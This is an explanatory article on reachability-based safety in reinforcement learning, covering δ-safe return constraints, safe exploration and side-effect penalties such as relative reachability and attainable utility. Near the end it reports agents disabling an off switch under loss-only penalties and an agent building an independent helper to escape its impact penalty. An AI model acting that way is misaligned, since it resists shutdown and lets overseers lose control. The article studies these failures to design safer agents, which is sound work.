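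Learning by trial and error usually needs a discount factor here too, and discounting can make a state look safe even when a distant crash is unavoidable. Suppose the margin is again 1 before a crash and −1 after it. In the discounted rule that Wang and colleagues describe, a state k steps before an unavoidable crash has a value of 1 − 2γ^k. At γ = 0.99, this is positive if the crash is at least 69 steps away, so a filter would treat the agent as safe. Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.9995 for their car, which raises the threshold to 1,386 steps.

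### Getting home when recalled

An agent that is still learning about its environment can't compute an exact kernel, because it doesn't know where its actions lead. Moldovan and Abbeel introduced a constraint for this case that has shaped later work on safe exploration. They imagine that someone recalls the agent at a random time T, and they call a policy δ-safe if the agent can then get home with probability at least δ. Formally, there must be one return policy π_r for which:

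E[ P(agent gets home from S_T using π_r) ] ≥ δ

S_T is the agent's state when it is recalled, and E is the expectation over both random outcomes and the agent's beliefs about its environment. If a rover is 90% sure that it can climb out of a valley, a plan to enter the valley and stay there meets a safety level of 0.9 but not 0.98.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why three simpler definitions fail:

- **Label each state or action safe or unsafe.** Safety can depend on how often the agent takes an action. If a mountain pass destroys a drone on 5% of crossings, four crossings leave an 81% chance of survival and five leave 77%. At a safety level of 0.8, the fourth crossing is acceptable and the fifth is not, although they are the same action in the same place.
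- **Require only that some way home exists.** Suppose the way back is on the left in one possible map and on the right in another, and the maps are equally likely. A way home certainly exists, but an agent that can try only one side has a 50% chance of finding it.
- **Plan with average probabilities.** Suppose a gate is equally likely to be always open or always locked. On average it opens half the time, so a planner using this average expects to get through within ten tries with a probability of 99.9%. The true probability is 50%, however often the agent tries.

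Their own definition avoids these errors but is hard to compute. They prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. To prove this, they turn a standard logic puzzle into a map whose paths are open only if certain statements are true. The agent has some chance of getting home exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

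They therefore replace the constraint with a stricter one that is easier to check. The agent plans with average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for every move whose result is uncertain. If a move either always works or never does, and the probability that it always works is p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p).

Suppose a gate on the way home is 80% likely to be open. In the average model, the agent always gets through eventually, after an average of 1.25 tries. The method subtracts a penalty of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per try, or 0.4 in total, so the estimated chance of getting home is 1 − 0.4 = 60%. The true chance is 80%. The estimated risk of failure is twice the true risk, as Moldovan and Abbeel found in their own grid example, but the estimate never makes a plan look safer than it is.

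The program first finds the best return policy from every state, then the best exploration policy that satisfies the stricter constraint. It can do both efficiently with linear programming. It replans after every step and treats its current position as the new home, so the safety level applies to each plan rather than to the whole mission, and small risks can add up across plans.

### Why the cautious rover explored more

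Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily drive into a crater and never get out. They scored the rover by how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain's height, measured as entropy, over 15,000 steps.

| Safety level | Information gained | Compared with no constraint |
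|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 2.4 times |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 3.9 times |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 11.2 times |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, where it had little left to discover. Its program sent it wherever the expected information gain was highest, on the assumption that it could always return. A constraint that used average probabilities without the penalty for uncertainty did equally badly, even at a safety level of 0.98.

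A cautious explorer can gather more information in total because it explores for longer before getting stuck. An explorer that gains 10 units of information a step, with a 1% chance of getting stuck each time, gathers about 1,000 units on average. With 5 units a step and a 0.1% chance of getting stuck, the average rises to about 5,000. Too much caution also limits exploration, and at a caution level of 1.0 the rover could not explore at all.

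The figures come from a single stretch of terrain, so the large advantage of 0.70 over 0.98 may be partly luck. The advantage of having some constraint is better supported, because in many randomly generated grid worlds, explorers with a safety constraint also uncovered more of the map than those without one.

### Safe to enter, reach and leave

The ability to return isn't enough if the agent can also damage itself on the way. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, consider a rover that knows where each move would take it but not which slopes are too steep. It starts from a small set of safe states and adds a new state only if it meets three conditions:

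- **Safe:** r(s′) − ε − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h for some state s′ already in the set. Here r measures safety, h is the lowest acceptable value, ε allows for measurement error, d is the distance between the new state s and s′, and L is the fastest rate at which safety can change.
- **Reachable:** one action leads from the set to the new state.
- **Returnable:** a path leads from the new state back to the set through states that meet the safety condition.

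Suppose the rover stands at a spot where the safety value r is 5 units above the minimum. If ε is 1 unit and r changes by at most 2 units per metre, the rover can count everything within (5 − 1)/2 = 2 m as safe. It moves to a spot in that range that it can reach and return from, takes another measurement and extends the safe set again.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their program explores every state it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, without entering an unsafe one. This guarantee depends on the safe starting set and the limit on how fast safety can change, since no program can learn safely without help or assumptions. Moldovan and Abbeel's method has no guarantee of complete exploration.

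In a test on Martian terrain with a steep hill and a crater, the program explored over 80% of the safely reachable area. A version without the return condition never tried a dangerous slope but quickly got stuck. A version with the return condition but no safety condition counted every location as one it could return from, crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. For this test, however, Turchetta and colleagues used less cautious settings than the proof requires, aiming for safety in each round of measurement rather than over the whole run.

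Mapping all the safe ground can waste effort if the rover needs only one route. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019), an ordinary program proposes where to go, and the rover checks only whether those places are safe. If it can't establish that a place is safe, it rules that place out and asks the program for another. This method kept the same conditions on reaching and leaving each place, and took far fewer measurements in the paper's experiments.

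### A price for closing off states

All these constraints treat certain losses as unacceptable. This is too rigid for a household robot, which could not break an egg to make an omelette if it always had to be able to restore the starting state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses a penalty instead. At each step, the robot receives its ordinary reward minus β × d(s; s′), where d measures how far the current state s departs from a baseline state s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

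The measure of departure starts from reachability:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ at 1, R is the probability of ever getting there. With γ at 0.99, a state that is certain but 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. Krakovna and colleagues compare two penalties built from R:

- unreachability = 1 − R(s; s′)
- relative reachability = the average over all states z of max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

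Unreachability measures only whether the agent can restore the baseline. Relative reachability adds up the losses across every state that the agent could have reached more easily from the baseline.

Suppose a room contains ten vases that the robot can break but not mend. Each is intact or broken, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible arrangements. With all ten intact, the robot can reach every arrangement, and each break halves the number it can still reach. The table uses γ = 1 and the intact room as the baseline.

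| Vases broken | Arrangements still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the latest break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 256 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 128 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Under the unreachability penalty, a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other nine. Relative reachability penalizes every break, but each penalty is smaller than the last. With β at 100, the penalty is 50 points for the first vase and 0.1 for the tenth. In a room with 100 vases, the total penalty for breaking all of them is only twice the penalty for breaking one.

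In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) found a measure that treats the vases more equally. They trained a network to give higher scores to states that tend to come later, such as those with more broken vases, and penalised increases in the score. Breaking 100 vases raised the score about 100 times as much as breaking one. The method needs no model of cause and effect, but it depends on whose actions the network learns from. If it learned from someone who repairs pottery, it could give intact vases higher scores than broken ones. Rahaman and colleagues therefore used random actions, which explore complicated environments poorly.

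### Compared with what?

The penalty also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices: the agent's starting state, the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted (the inaction baseline), and the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action (the stepwise baseline). They built small grid tasks in which a poor penalty leads to recognisably bad behaviour.

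In the sushi task, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Once the person eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. A relative reachability penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline therefore gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt, even though the person is supposed to eat the sushi.

In the vase task, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the rescued vase counts as a departure from the inaction baseline at every later step. The agent therefore collects its points and puts the vase back on the belt.

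In the box task, the agent has to push a box out of its way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the starting state. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum on both routes, so the agent takes the short one.

| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
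|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | Leaves the dish | Keeps the vase safe | Pushes it into the corner |
| Relative reachability, starting state | Takes the dish | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves it movable |
| Relative reachability, inaction (γ = 0.99) | Leaves the dish | Puts the vase back | Leaves it movable |
| Unreachability, stepwise | Leaves the dish | Keeps the vase safe | Pushes it into the corner |
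| Relative reachability, stepwise | Leaves the dish | Keeps the vase safe | Leaves it movable |

Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided all three problems. But for each penalty and task, Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight β that did best on a score that measured what the designers wanted and was hidden from the agent. A designer facing a new task has no such score, so the results show that a good weight exists, but not that anyone could find it in advance.

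A penalty that uses the stepwise baseline also has to account for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it will be broken in the baseline too. The penalty therefore compares two predicted futures in which the agent does nothing more, one after its last action and one in which it skips that action.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline when it would be disastrous. A self-driving car would crash if it stopped steering on a winding road, so the stepwise baseline does not penalize it for spilling coffee on the seats, which the crash would have ruined anyway. The stepwise baseline also removes the reason to undo temporary changes. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the example of a robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries and should close it again.

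### Goals instead of states

Attainable utility, a measure by Alexander Turner and colleagues, generalises relative reachability by replacing the list of states with a list of goals. It is the average change in how well the agent could achieve each goal:

attainable utility penalty = average over goals r of | V_r(s′) − V_r(s) |

V_r is the most reward the agent could get under goal r. If there is one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state, the measure is closely related to relative reachability. But the designer can choose other goals. With ten goals for the room, one per vase, each giving 1 point if its vase is intact at the end, every broken vase adds 0.1 to the penalty, no matter how many are already broken. In the three grid tasks, attainable utility with the stepwise baseline did as well as relative reachability.

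The vertical bars make the penalty apply to gains in capability as well as losses, which matters when someone may switch the agent off. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable an off switch before it ended their task. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or attainable utility penalised only losses. They did not disable it when the measure penalised any change. This is probably because an agent that stays on can reach more than one that is switched off, so disabling the switch counts as a gain. But penalising gains also discourages useful changes, such as unlocking a door the agent needs to go through.

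An agent may also avoid a penalty for gaining abilities by building a second machine. The penalty is based only on what the first agent can achieve, so a powerful, independent helper may add little to it. Naiff and Goel report that this loophole affects penalties for gaining abilities but not for losing them.

### Weights, models and omelettes

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so what it protects depends on how the designer describes the world. If the model of the room includes one permanent scratch on the table as well as the vases, scratching the table halves the number of reachable states and incurs a penalty of 0.5, the same as breaking the first vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback. Some judgement about which changes matter more seems unavoidable. Naiff and Goel describe a machine that calculates that its actions will slightly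 shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, this shift would outweigh killing everyone on Earth.

The exact calculation is possible only in small worlds because it compares every pair of states, about a million pairs for 10 vases and a trillion for 20. It also needs a simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a smaller set of representative states, but then the designer has to choose them.

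Simulators are also useful for agents that act through software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) says that researchers have studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly in tests, for example by having another language model imitate the real tools. Such tests can reveal a harmful action before it happens, but they don't by themselves teach the agent to avoid it.

A subtler difficulty is that the irreversible acts a task requires can reduce the penalty for later, unnecessary ones. Suppose a robot has to break three eggs for an omelette worth 100 points, β is 50, and a shortcut past a vase would save the robot 5 points but break the vase. The penalty for breaking the eggs is 50 × 0.875, or about 44 points, so the robot makes the omelette, as it should. If it passes the vase before cooking, the penalty for breaking it would be 25 points, so the robot goes round.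 After cooking, only an eighth of the original states are still reachable. Breaking the vase halves that eighth, for a penalty of 50/16, or about 3 points, so the robot takes the shortcut.

A designer could avoid this by using attainable utility with a separate goal for the vase and none for the eggs. But the designer would then have to specify in advance that the vase matters and the eggs don't, which a general penalty on side effects was supposed to make unnecessary.

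### The agent, its way home, or its surroundings

The three uses of reachability protect different things.

| Form | What must stay reachable | What it protects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability kernel | An endless path outside the forbidden states | The agent | A harmless place with no way out |
| Return constraint | Home | The way back | Damage done during the trip |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility | What the agent could have reached or achieved from the baseline | The surroundings, as far as the agent can affect them | Other beings' options |

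A rover stuck at the bottom of a crater is still in its viability kernel if it can sit there undamaged for ever, but it has failed its return constraint. A drone can meet its return constraint by flying home even if it knocked over ten vases on the way. Relative reachability would penalise both outcomes, as well as the agent's own destruction. A wrecked robot can no longer change how the vases are arranged, so the penalty for wrecking itself is about 0.999, almost the same as for breaking all ten. A robot that had to choose between wrecking itself and breaking nine vases, which has a penalty of 0.998, would break the vases, though many owners would prefer this too.

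These penalties can also overlook serious harm to people. If a robot locks someone in a room and keeps the key, it can still open the door at any time. With γ at 1, every state is as reachable for the robot as before, so the relative reachability penalty is zero, although the person can no longer leave. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same criticism of attainable utility, that the futures it protects are the agent's own options. The paper instead starts with a constraint on harm to the being in the agent's care, which applies before any objective is used to choose among the remaining actions. Under such a constraint, no reward could justify locking the person in, provided the designer had defined harm to include it.
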